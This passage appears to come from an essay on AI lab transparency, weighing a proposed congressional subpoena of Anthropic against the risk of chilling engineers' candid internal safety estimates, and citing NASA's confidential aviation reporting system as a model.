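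The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic for its evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. He accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but thinks legislators should see the full version and whatever else the company knows.

A subpoena could reveal engineers' private estimates once but discourage them from recording candid estimates afterwards. An engineer who writes "40% chance this safeguard fails" in an internal survey might see that number in a newspaper or a lawsuit two years later. The company's lawyers might therefore advise her to discuss such estimates only by phone. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be at AI labs, but such advice from even a few lawyers could make internal surveys unreliable.

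Aviation's confidential reporting system is one model for protecting candor. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A similar system for AI could keep individual answers out of court while requiring labs to publish the overall results. Those results shouldn't get the same protection, or a lab could hide that half its safety staff had expected an accident.
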